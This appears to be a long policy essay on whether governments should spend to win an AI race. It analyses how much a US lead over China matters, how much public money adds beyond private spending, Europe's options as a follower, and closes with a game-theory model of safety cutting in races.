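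A country might want a wide lead because analysts can measure only the models that companies release or describe, and because a thief who copied a model's parameters could erase the lead overnight. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University calls the gap "narrow and fragile". The danger from a lead of a given length also grows as the technology advances, so a seven-month lead may have been harmless in 2024 but may not be in 2028.

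Anthropic gives a figure for the lead, 12 to 24 months, but no calculation showing why six months would be too few or thirty too many. Without such a calculation, the measured lead does not affect the policy. Someone who would recommend the same spending whether the lead was three months or thirty is not basing the recommendation on its size, and by that reasoning no amount of investment would ever be enough.

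### Who promotes the race story

Companies that would benefit from rapid investment have done much to spread the idea of an AI race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, based on a forthcoming academic paper, traces the idea to 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators investigating a Facebook privacy scandal that regulation could leave American companies behind Chinese ones. The defence contractors Palantir and Scale AI cited China when asking for more military spending on AI, and both won large contracts. After Donald Trump's inauguration in 2025, Scale's chief executive bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that America "Must Win the AI War".

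Transformer discloses that its main funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), also funded some of the think tanks that shaped the Biden administration's chip controls, so not all of the influence came from companies seeking contracts. A motive also doesn't make a claim false, and the measured lead would be the same if nobody had lobbied.

A better test is whether advocates support the measures that their own argument requires. Anthropic does, in that it wants strict chip controls and is giving up revenue to prevent distillation, although it also gains when its competitors have less compute. Others do not. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that China is "nanoseconds behind", but he wants to sell it more chips. David Sacks told an interviewer that "every month counts", but as Trump's AI adviser he pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad. Nvidia argues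 that Chinese developers who use its chips will stay dependent on American technology. That might be true of developers' habits, but the Institute for Progress estimates that every doubling of Chinese compute would take about three months off the lead that chips provide.

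## What government money and policy can add

Premise 5 is that government action now can change who is ahead in AI or how soon a capability arrives. Whether it can depends on additionality, the part of an investment's result that would not have happened without it. A public programme can produce something without adding much, because American companies are already building on a scale that no federal AI budget approaches.

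### Additionality in numbers

Suppose Congress votes $50 billion for AI data centres, and companies would have spent 60% of that sum on the same data centres anyway.

added investment = public money × (1 − share that would have happened anyway)

If 60% of a $50 billion programme pays for things companies would have built anyway, the programme adds $20 billion of investment. That is under 3% of the roughly $740 billion that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend in 2026. The other $30 billion mostly goes to the companies' shareholders. Nobody can observe the 60% directly, and companies that apply for the money have an incentive to say they would have built nothing without it.

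Even the $20 billion may be too high, because while memory is sold out, a subsidised buyer mostly gets chips that someone else would have bought.

Now suppose the government instead spends $1 billion on transformers and grid engineers, and as a result 5% of the four companies' planned investment, or $37 billion, comes into use a year earlier. If equipment lasts five years, the $50 billion programme gives $20 billion of extra equipment for five years, or two dollar-years of use per public dollar. The grid programme gives 37 dollar-years. These figures are invented, but the grid programme would still give more use per public dollar if officials had overestimated its effect tenfold. The comparison only works if a lack of grid capacity is delaying private investment. If companies are waiting for memory chips, new transformers bring nothing forward.

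### Permits and power

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 relies heavily on removing bottlenecks. Morgan Lewis' *America's AI Action Plan Encourages Reforms for Rapid Data Center Buildout* (2025) lists the plan's proposals for data centres. They include a "categorical exclusion", under which types of project that do not normally do significant environmental harm can skip a full environmental review. The plan would also bring more data centres and their power supply into FAST-41, a process that puts federal agencies' reviews of a large project on one public timetable.

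The White House began to carry this out the same day with an executive order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). The order covers AI data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of power, according to Data Center Frontier's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The American Public Power Association adds that the order opens federal land, including military bases, to data centres and power plants.

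These measures cost the treasury little and are meant to shorten "time to power", which Mondaq's *Energy, Data Centers and the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* calls the biggest issue for new data centres. But a faster review does not shorten the wait for a gas turbine, and a federal order cannot replace county approval. Developers also need state approvals, as Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Seeks to Streamline Federal Permitting for Data Centers* notes. The building boom since July 2025 is weak evidence that the order worked, because the largest companies' capital spending was already growing fast before then.

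Local opposition to data centres is becoming another bottleneck. *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) mentions polling in which 71% of Americans opposed building them. SiliconANGLE reports that several state and local governments have paused construction, and that data centres usually create far more temporary construction jobs than permanent ones.

Trump replies that towns that refuse data centres are giving up jobs and tax revenue, and he told TIME that the centres had brought Loudoun County in Virginia $1.5 billion. The tax argument is a good one for the town that gets the building, but it is weaker for people elsewhere on the same grid, who may pay higher electricity bills and receive none of the tax. In Axios' *Trump says communities that oppose data centers are "making a mistake"* (2026), he says that the companies are building their own power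 plants. Many are, but they compete with the utilities for turbines.

Some federal money does go toward easing the equipment shortage. The Federation of American Scientists' *One Year into the Trump Administration* describes a reshuffle of energy funds in which Congress set aside $375 million for American production of transformers and other grid parts. That is 0.05% of what the four companies plan to spend this year, a surprisingly small amount if the shortage is as serious as developers say.

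### Public research computing

Researchers outside the companies are short of chips, and no investor will buy chips for them. University researchers who have any AI chips typically have between one and eight, while industry researchers may have thousands, according to a Stanford report quoted in the Atlantic Council's *AI innovation*. Federal spending on AI research has stayed at about $3.3 billion a year for four years, roughly what the four companies now spend in a day and a half. The National AI Research Resource, a public-private program, has lent computing power to academics and small businesses since 2024, but many still struggle to get it.

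Government funding for basic AI research is likely to support work that would not otherwise happen. Companies have little commercial reason to fund open research on why models behave as they do, or ideas that may take 20 years to become useful. Deep learning and reinforcement learning, the methods behind today's models, both came out of federally funded university laboratories. But this funding produces results slowly, so even if supporting doctoral students is a good investment over 20 years, it will not give a government a longer lead by 2028.

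The best-known current programme is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, says it aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that about 15 agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and that companies have promised another $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and similar support.

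The Genesis Mission had 297 projects in its first year, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Twelve of them shared $159 million in October, an average of about $13 million each, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026). One will simulate a fusion device, and another aims to cut the time needed to design specialised microchips from months to minutes.

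This programme uses AI in science and has little to do with who has the best model. The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood estimates that two of its new machines, Lux and Equinox, have about 10,000 chips each. Even if each chip were equivalent to three H100s, the two machines together would have 1% of the computing power that the five leading developers used at the end of 2025.

Genesis also shows that public money for AI can displace other public spending. Lockwood writes that the mission began without additional funding. IFP found in *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* that most of the $320 million in early awards, and of a further $294 million on offer, came from the Energy Department's regular budget. For 2027 the administration asked to move $1.2 billion from hydrogen projects to AI supercomputers and quantum computing. The same request would cut the department's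 Office of Science by $1.1 billion, or 13% (Zhang 2026, *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research*). The American Physical Society protested against this and a 54% cut to the National Science Foundation in a letter to its members (APS 2026). The science journalist Adrian Cho had already quoted an observer of the department who warned that "we can't abandon the rest of science".

Darío Gil, who runs Genesis, denies diverting research funds to it. Supporters could also argue that AI will let scientists do more with less, and productivity gains could offset some of the cuts. A 15% rise in productivity would offset a 13% cut (1 ÷ 0.87 ≈ 1.15). Offsetting a 54% cut would take a 2.2-fold rise, which is more than Genesis's ten-year goal, and the cut would take effect immediately.

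Both chambers of Congress rejected the $1.2 billion request, but a Senate draft would allow Genesis about $468 million. Lawmakers have not settled the final figure, and temporary funding runs out on 11 December.

### Guaranteed purchases

A maker of electrical transformers may hesitate to build a factory because demand could collapse before the factory has paid for itself. If the government signs a ten-year order, it takes on much of that risk, and banks will lend against the contract. The government pays only when the transformers arrive.

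Congress votes most money one year at a time, which makes long commitments difficult. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) therefore recommended "broad multiyear contracting authority", with funding, for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also recommended that the defence secretary give AI equipment a "DX rating", the highest priority under a system that obliges suppliers to fill some government orders before others. A long contract can lead a supplier to build a new factory, whereas a priority rating gets one buyer's orders filled sooner by making other buyers wait.

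Purchase guarantees suit grid equipment better than chips, because an electrical transformer ordered today will still be useful in 2036, while a chip loses most of its value within a few years. Private customers have also reportedly offered to pay for new memory production lines, so a federal guarantee to buy memory chips might add nothing.

The supplier also has to trust the buyer. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* reports that Anthropic lost its Defense Department contract over its objections to autonomous weapons and surveillance, and that the department then named the company a supply chain risk. Courts have since disagreed about whether the designation was lawful. A company that had borrowed against such a contract would have been in serious trouble, and a company that feared this outcome might not raise its objections.

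### Loans and guarantees

When a government guarantees a loan, it promises to repay the lender if the borrower cannot. In the deal that financed Anthropic's leased chips, lenders charged 2.75 percentage points less interest on the largest portion that Broadcom guaranteed than on the unguaranteed portion. On a $10 billion loan, that difference would be $275 million a year. A federal guarantee could save developers a similar amount, but only because taxpayers would take on the risk that lenders charge for.

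A federal guarantee would also be poor value in deals like this one, because Broadcom had already provided a guarantee and the chips were on their way. It would benefit Broadcom most.

Public loans do more for small suppliers than for firms with a large backer such as Broadcom. The Defense Department has lent $620 million to Vulcan Elements and $80 million to ReElement Technologies, whose products include purified materials for magnets, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. Congress also put $150 million into Title 17, the Energy Department's loan programme. But firms that are sure to repay can usually borrow elsewhere, so a public lender that funds only projects that could not go ahead without it will end up with riskier borrowers. Guarantees also cost almost nothing when officials sign them, so officials can easily sign too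 many.

### Equity stakes

If the government buys shares in a company, taxpayers get part of the profit when the company does well. The Trump administration had made 43 deals for shares or rights to buy them by October, according to Mint, which cites an estimate of about $30 billion in total. The largest is an $8.9 billion purchase of roughly a tenth of the chip maker Intel in August 2025. That stake's value reached $61 billion this year, then fell sharply to about $41 billion.

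The government may next take stakes in AI developers. In a TIME interview published on 1 October, Trump ruled out nationalising them but said "I might" when asked about taking shares. OpenAI had reportedly offered a 5% stake in July, while Anthropic and the administration denied having discussed one. By December Trump was also considering a stake in Nvidia. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent objected that Nvidia does not need government aid, according to Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026).

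Bessent's objection is about additionality, and whether it holds depends on how the government gets its shares. If a company sells new shares to the government, it receives cash that it can spend on chips. If the government buys existing shares, the cash goes to whoever sold them. If the company donates shares, it receives no cash to build data centres.

OpenAI's proposal seems to be a donation of shares. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) describes it as a way to give the public part of AI's gains, perhaps through investment accounts for households. That may be a good idea, but it would redistribute wealth, much like a tax, and has no bearing on how fast capabilities improve. ArcaMax also reports that it is unclear how the government would acquire the shares or how many shares companies would hand over.

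The Intel profit doesn't show additionality either, because it came from a rise in the share price, and any private investor could have bought the shares. To show it, the administration would have to identify a factory that Intel would not otherwise have built.

Free-market critics object mainly to the government's double role. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, compares the government to a referee with a personal stake in the teams. This autumn, for example, the Commerce Department announced a deal to fund four companies, including Commonwealth Fusion Systems, in exchange for shares, and the Energy Department chose the same company for one of its Genesis awards. Nothing suggests that one decision influenced the other, but a rival that lost out could reasonably wonder whether it did.

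Nvidia would be an even harder case, since Trump personally holds tens of millions of dollars' worth of its shares. The White House says outside institutions manage his investments. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, have signalled that they want to investigate the stakes.

Owning a stake in a company also gives the government a financial reason to help it grow. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2% of a company worth $3 trillion would be worth $60 billion. If regulators delayed a dangerous model and the company's value fell by 10%, the government's own decision would cost it $6 billion.

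There is a fair argument for government stakes in companies that supply critical materials and parts. According to a CSIS report cited by CBS News, public investment can make supplies of rare metals and electronic components more secure, which private owners have little reason to pay for. That reasoning is much harder to apply to OpenAI or Nvidia, which have no trouble attracting investors.

A government that mainly wants influence over an AI company could also take a "golden share" like the one the U.S. government holds in U.S. Steel, which lets it veto some corporate decisions. If the share paid no profits, it would give officials no financial reason to regulate the company leniently.

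### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The most direct option is for the state to run the effort itself. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's top recommendation was for Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. All 12 commissioners approved the report, but the recommendation included no funding amount. Two years later no such programme exists, though officials like the comparison, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright has called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

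Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, a study for Epoch AI, estimated what such a project could do by the end of 2027. They assumed that the government would start it, that companies would pool their AI chips in it, and that spending would match the peak of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme as a share of the economy. Those peaks were 0.4% and 0.8% of GDP, or about $122 billion and $244 billion a year today. For the larger sum, spent for three years, they calculated the size of a 100-day training run like this:

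0.8 × $244 billion × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × 2.2 × 10^10 × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10^29 operations

The factor of 0.8 is the share of the money spent on hardware, and the bracket adds up three years in which each dollar buys 30% more computing than the year before. An H100 does 2.2 × 10^10 operations a second per dollar of its price, and 100 days have 8.64 million seconds. The factor of 0.4 allows for chips running well below top speed, and the factor of 2 allows for less precise arithmetic that runs twice as fast.

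Berg and Ho also extended the trend in Nvidia's American sales, which gave 27 million H100-equivalents and a training run of about 3 × 10^29 operations. They settled on 2 × 10^29, about 500 times the largest run known when they wrote, and thought this would put training about two years ahead of schedule.

They estimate the power needed at 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Plans for 2027 already included 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity, and the government could use emergency powers to claim it. Much of that capacity was meant for data centres anyway, so claiming it would again redirect power more than add it. The 7.4 gigawatt estimate may also be too low, because it assumes that the chips draw 40% of their full power. If the site had to be able to run all of them at full power, the estimate would be 18.5 gigawatts with the other assumptions unchanged.

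Private investment has overtaken part of this estimate. If the world's stock of 16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 triples twice more by the end of 2027, the estimate's 27 million will be under a fifth of the total. The $244 billion a year, which seemed enormous in 2025, is a third of what four companies are now spending on their own initiative.

A state project could still help by pooling the companies' chips, which looks likely to lengthen the American lead over China by more than any subsidy would. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling would, without any new money, give the largest project four to five times as much compute and bring bigger training runs forward by about a year. By the Institute for Progress's rule of thumb of 3.25 months for each doubling of compute, the extra compute would lengthen the lead by about seven months, or half that if Chinese companies kept copying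 American models.

But the merger would give only a one-time gain, because compute would grow no faster afterward than before. It would also take chips from other uses. Companies use about half of their chips to serve customers, whose payments fund the next purchase, and most of the rest for experiments. Berg and Ho themselves warn that developers need time for trial runs before a very large one, and that huge orders could push up prices. They also warn that a war over Taiwan, the most likely reason for such a project, could cut off the chip supply. Their date also assumed that work would begin in 2025.

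The American government started and ran the Manhattan Project and understood the science, as Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* points out, but today companies have the expertise. A national AI project would therefore probably depend on the same executives it was supposed to direct, and it would give the leading companies public money and a protected position.

War on the Rocks takes the worry about control seriously but does not advocate a race. It objects that a few unelected executives decide when to release models that could harm millions of people, and it calls for oversight and regulation of every company involved. Congress could pass such rules without merging the companies or buying chips.

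## Choices for countries behind the frontier

More American spending on AI might extend an American lead, but most countries don't have a lead. If Italy doubled its spending on AI, the same American and Chinese companies would still have the best models. For Italy, premise 4 has to be about preventing a loss, such as a foreign company or government withdrawing a model that Italian hospitals and ministries depend on. Premise 5 becomes the question of whether Italy's own spending can prevent that loss.

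A country behind the frontier can get a capability later for much less than the leader paid to be first, provided that someone will still sell it or publish the methods behind it. Its government can try to build a frontier developer, host computing within its borders, follow the frontier cheaply after a delay, or rent foreign models and spend its money on using them well.

### Europe's position

Europe has scientists, savings and a huge market, but it makes few leading models. Jim Hagemann Snabe, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI, gave the European Commission a blueprint on 30 November 2026. It lists 59 important models from the United States in 2025, 35 from China and two from Europe, including Britain, according to *Europa vrea să recupereze decalajul față de SUA și China* in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. The blueprint also estimates that by the end of 2026 two American data-centre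 sites will together have more AI capacity than all of Europe.

*Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025), a report by RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, argues that Europe should treat AGI as urgent and plan for it even though its arrival is uncertain. The report reviews about 300 sources, compares the main forecasts, and finds no shortage of compute, data or better algorithms that would clearly stop progress before AGI. It concludes that AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier, and could shift economic and military power between countries. It argues that preparing for an early date builds capacity that stays useful if progress slows, whereas preparing for a late one could leave Europe exposed.

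This argument is persuasive for investment in expert officials and power lines, but much weaker for AI chips, which lose most of their value within a few years whether or not AGI arrives.

Negele and colleagues judged Europe unprepared. European models were six to 12 months behind the best, and Europe hosted nearly 5% of the world's AI computing power. The dataset behind that figure covers only 10% to 20% of AI supercomputers and overrepresents government machines, so the true share could be quite different. Industrial electricity cost 158% more in the EU than in the United States in 2023, and approval for a new data centre took about four years on average.

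### Building a frontier developer

A domestic frontier developer would give a country the most independence. No foreign government could withdraw its models, and its researchers would know from experience how such systems work. But it would still need American-designed chips, and it would cost far more than current European plans provide for. OpenAI alone plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

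According to *Built for Purpose?* (Sieker 2025), a study for the Berlin think tank Interface and the Bertelsmann foundation, developers had trained 36 models with more than 10^25 operations by October 2025. Five companies made 25 of them. The French company Mistral, Europe's only entrant, made two.

A company slightly behind the frontier also earns far less than the leader. Negele and colleagues report that OpenAI reached $10 billion in annualised revenue by June 2025, while Mistral expected $60 million for the whole year. A government that funded a European challenger would probably have to keep paying, because a company a few months behind may never earn enough for its next, larger training run.

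In *Advanced AI* (2024), Daan Juijn, who later co-wrote the RAND Europe report, therefore advised the EU to stop using its public supercomputers for "inadequate endeavors" to train competitive general models. He wanted them used for safety research and for large specialised models that the leading companies were unlikely to build, in fields such as medicine and climate science.

European governments have since become more ambitious. A Franco-German summit in November 2025 announced a "Frontier AI Initiative". The Commission has a separate plan with the same name, which would give the winners of a competition free time on public supercomputers. Neither had a published budget when Negele and colleagues finished their research.

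They also raise the possibility of a joint project with Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea, or of joining an American-led one. Sharing the cost would make it affordable. But the partners would have to agree in advance on who could use the model in a crisis, when their national interests are most likely to diverge.

### Hosting the computing

The EU's biggest commitment is to data centres. In February 2025 Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced AI "gigafactories", sites with at least 100,000 advanced chips each, where developers would train very large models. A tender for up to seven of them opened in July 2026. The Commission expects about €30 billion of investment, with at most €10 billion from EU and national budgets and at least €20 billion from private investors (Avcioglu, 2026, *EU launches tender for up to 7 AI gigafactories*).

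According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), governments promise to buy computing time once a site is running, which gives investors some guaranteed income, but public money will not pay for construction. The EU caps its own purchases at 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and participating countries must at least match them. The resulting 34% excludes the building, network connections, electricity and staff. Fakti's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* reports that only €1 billion of the €5 billion promised by the EU itself is available now, because the rest depends on a budget for 2028 to 2034 that member states have not agreed.

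Bidders for the EU's AI gigafactories have hesitated. Telefónica, Orange, Nokia and the Nordic operator Telia have joined consortia, but Deutsche Telekom is wary of the economics, according to TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance*. All bids were originally due on 12 November, but the organisers have moved the deadline for the larger sites to 3 December and then to 30 December, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. The Commission still hopes to choose winners in early 2027.

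**Demand for the sites.** Sieker argues that only frontier developers create the very large workloads the sites were meant for, and Europe has one such developer. He recommends serving many smaller customers instead, with software and support that ordinary cloud companies do not provide. His colleague Julia Hess told Science|Business that the original goal of training frontier models there was "no longer really on the table" in the short term. Participants in the tender told the news site Reporter that very few companies want to rent computing power to train their own models. The tender calls for an even split between training and running models, but industry experts estimate that about 70% of current demand is for running them. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2025) says that running models is better done close to users and does not need one giant site.

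The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied in Techzine's *EU's €20B AI gigafactory plan faces growing backlash* that the plan is about "sovereign compute", not raw computing power. Part of the criticism is also weaker now than when Sieker wrote in October 2025. AI companies' revenue has since soared and memory chips have sold out, so European data centres are less likely to stand empty than they seemed then.

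The gigafactory tender lets large American cloud companies act as main customers, and Open Future points out that the services they run there may fall outside the sovereignty conditions. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are on course to account for about 65% of European data-centre demand by 2028. If they rented most of a gigafactory, investors would get their money back and the host region would gain some jobs, but Europe could remain about as dependent on American companies as before, because Europeans would be guaranteed only the computing hours that governments had bought.

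Snabe's blueprint proposes raising Europe's share of the world's AI computing capacity from under 5% to 15% by 2030, according to Fakti's *EU Has 18 Months to Catch Up with the US and China*. The world's total now more than doubles each year. Even if it only doubled each year for the next four years, it would grow 16-fold, and Europe's capacity would have to grow 48-fold to triple its share.

The Commission expects the power capacity of all Europe's data centres to little more than double, from about 12 gigawatts in 2025 to 28 in 2030, according to The National's *'Making our own choices'* (2026). Newer chips do more work per watt, and AI will take a larger share of the capacity, but those two changes would have to supply a further 20-fold increase.

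The gigafactories would contribute little towards the target. Seven sites with 100,000 H100-equivalents each would have had about 4% of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025. If the world's stock triples in both 2026 and 2027, that share would fall below 0.5% before the first site opens. The sites will probably be larger, since 100,000 is a minimum, but at three times that size their share would still be under 1.5%.

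Britain relies more on foreign investors. Negele and colleagues describe a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million and a technology agreement with the United States that involves £31 billion of investment in British AI infrastructure. This investment brings computing to Britain without giving its government control, and investors can back out, as OpenAI has done with its plans for a British branch of its Stargate data-centre project.

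The AI Security Institute was Britain's cheapest investment in AI and may have been its most useful. The government gave it a further £240 million in 2025, and its researchers have wide access to test leading American models. Negele and colleagues credit the institute's expertise with helping Britain to lead in several areas of AI policy. The EU's AI Office, which has far more legal power, started with €46 million.

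### Following the frontier at a lower price

A follower can wait for chips to get cheaper and for better methods to become public. CNAS's *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024) estimated that the cost of training a model with a given capability falls about 1,000-fold in five years. That is about fourfold a year, since the fifth root of 1,000 is almost exactly 4:

cost after t months = original cost × (1/4)^(t/12)

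A capability that cost $1 billion to reach would therefore cost about $500 million six months later and $250 million after a year.

Estimates of the yearly gain from better methods differ widely, so the table uses three of them, together with Epoch AI's figure of a 1.5-fold yearly gain in chip performance per dollar.

| Yearly gain from better methods | Yearly fall in cost, with cheaper chips | Cost after 6 months | Cost after 12 months | Cost after 24 months |
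|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× (Gundlach) | 2.4× | $650 million | $420 million | $170 million |
| 2.7× (Ho and colleagues, 2024) | 4× | $500 million | $250 million | $63 million |
| 10× (Ho's guess, 2026) | 15× | $260 million | $67 million | $4 million |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about 40 after two years, so a finance ministry should not treat the fourfold figure as a constant. Direct measurements are no more precise. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives estimates ranging from 0.1 to 1.6 units on the same scale for the yearly rise in capability at a fixed amount of training compute.

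The cost of running models is easier to observe, because companies publish prices. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that better methods cut the price of running open-weight models, at a fixed test score, by a factor of about three a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* adds a factor of 1.3 for better hardware. Together they again give a roughly fourfold fall in price each year, although this figure doesn't cover the cost of training.

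The formula overstates a follower's costs in one respect, because a follower can learn from published results and skip some of the experiments that take up most of a leader's R&D compute. In other respects it is too optimistic.

The formula covers only training costs, but a follower that spends less on training may pay more for each answer its model gives. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that developers can cut the compute per answer about tenfold by using ten to 100 times as much compute in training. A follower that saved $750 million on training but spent an extra $500 million a year on serving users would be worse off within two years.

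A country that waits for costs to fall depends on chips and methods developed elsewhere, and could lose access to either. If it could not buy newer chips, it would benefit only from better methods. At Ho and colleagues' rate, a capability that costs $1 billion today would cost that country about $370 million after a year, instead of $250 million with newer chips. CNAS estimated that developers without newer hardware could still match former frontier models after two to three years, but only if improved methods remained widely available. Leading companies now publish much less about their methods.

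A country behind the frontier can avoid training costs by downloading an open-weight model. Nobody can take that copy back, but the developer can decline to release the next version. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so a European government that relied on them would be replacing one foreign supplier with another.

A follower with a fixed budget falls further behind as the leader spends more. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of frontier training runs grows about 3.5-fold a year. Suppose the leader's latest run cost $1 billion and the follower spends $250 million a year. Today the follower can match the model that the leader trained about six months ago for roughly $520 million. In a year, $250 million will buy the capability of today's $1 billion model, so the follower will be 12 months behind. A year later it will be almost 18 months behind. To stay six months behind, it would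 have to increase its budget 3.5-fold every year, as the leader does.

How much a lag matters depends on the use. A hospital's system for transcribing doctors' notes does not get worse when a better model appears abroad, so a model from last year may be good enough. A bank using the same model to defend itself against hackers who have newer ones is in a much worse position. Fast following is therefore a sensible way to get most civilian benefits, but it is risky for security.

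### Renting models and investing in adoption

Renting access to AI models costs almost nothing in advance, and the customer benefits from falling prices without paying for any research. The price of reaching a fixed score has fallen between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test. Both better technology and competition between suppliers contributed to these declines. A government that rents can spend its money on training staff, connecting records and reorganising work, which produce much of the economic gain.

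Europe has plenty of room to increase its use of AI. Eurostat figures cited by Negele and colleagues show that 13.5% of EU firms used AI in 2024. The share was 41% among large firms and 11% among small ones, and 24% in Denmark compared with 4% in Romania. In a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 82% of respondents in North America and 80% in Europe reported some use of AI at their organisation. The differences within Europe are much larger, and Romanian firms would not need a European frontier model to catch up with Danish ones.

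Snabe's blueprint focuses mainly on adoption. He says Europe has 12 to 18 months to speed it up and argues that Europe's strengths are its engineering knowledge, industrial data and factories, according to Reuters' *EU envoy sounds alarm on Europe's AI lag*. About one in five companies now uses AI, mostly for writing, marketing and office work. The EU's existing adoption strategy has €1 billion for 11 sectors, a tenth of the maximum public contribution to the gigafactories.

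The main danger of relying on foreign AI is that the supplier could cut off access. Von der Leyen warned when she received the blueprint that if Europe relies on foreign AI, "our progress will be at the mercy of others", as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Von der Leyen urges Europe to accelerate AI adoption and tech sovereignty*. The Biden administration wrote a rule that would have limited the number of advanced chips that 18 EU countries could buy and controlled access to the parameters of closed models. The Trump administration revoked it, but it showed that NATO membership did not guarantee access. A shortage could cause a milder version of this problem if American cloud companies served American customers first.

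Europe could threaten to retaliate by withholding ASML's chipmaking machines or access to the EU's 440 million consumers, a market that American developers need to recover their costs. Negele and colleagues doubt that either threat would be easy to use against Washington. An American division of ASML makes its lasers, and Europe depends on the United States for defence, energy and cloud services. Export controls are also mainly a national matter, so the Dutch government would have to take most of the risk for the rest of Europe.

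Market size has worked better for setting rules. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. But a company's willingness to accept paperwork to keep its customers does not show that it would keep a model running against its own government's orders.

### Combining the options

Negele and colleagues suggest that Europe decide how much control it needs for each use of AI. Military, intelligence and critical infrastructure systems probably require full European control, while less sensitive services could rely on foreign suppliers that give credible assurances of continuity. A country taking this approach might run open-weight models on its own secure computers for the army and the power grid, and rent better models for almost everything else. It would need much less computing power than a country that tried to be self-sufficient, and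 the secure system could keep essential services going if a foreign supplier withdrew.

They do not recommend a budget. Their main proposal is for von der Leyen to commission an "AGI Preparedness Report", finished within about six months and led by someone with both technical credibility and high political standing. They give three reasons for planning before spending. First, hundreds of billions of euros for data centres could be wasted if the technology changed, and Europe may get only a few chances to choose well. Second, AGI would affect defence, taxes and jobs together, while separate departments and 27 governments handle those subjects. Third, technical details can change which investments make sense. For example, developers have shifted from ever larger training runs towards using more compute for each answer, which calls for a different kind of data centre. The complaint that the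 gigafactory tender reserves too much capacity for training suggests that this last concern was justified.

Critics could object that Europe already produces many reports. Negele and colleagues use Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness as their model, and they acknowledge that only 43 of its 383 recommendations had been fully implemented a year later. They reply that the report changed the terms of debate and made inaction harder to defend, but that is a modest achievement if AGI could arrive by 2030.

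Delaying investment for a six-month study would do little harm where waiting lowers the price, as it does for training runs. But grid connections and building permits take years, and waiting only lengthens the queue, so Europe could start on those now. New power lines would also serve factories and electric cars, so they would be worth having even if the data centres were never built.

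## Risks that come with speed

Europe does not set the pace of frontier development. For the companies and governments that do, premise 6 depends on how much extra risk they take on by hurrying.

A developer that finishes training a model can use the next few weeks to test it, look for signs that it deceives people, and fix what it finds. A rival may use those weeks to put its staff and chips into a stronger model. If customers or militaries reward whoever comes first, being careful puts a developer at a disadvantage, so every developer has a reason to check a little less than the others do. The whole field can gradually become more dangerous this way even if nobody in it is reckless.

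### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s.

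A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The larger µ is, the more skill matters compared with recklessness. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, so a reckless beginner can beat a careful expert if µ is small but will seldom do so if µ is large.

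Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All of them then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the cut gains it ε × s × e/µ. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

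s = µ / (e × n), or 1 if that is smaller

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ = 2:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
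| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

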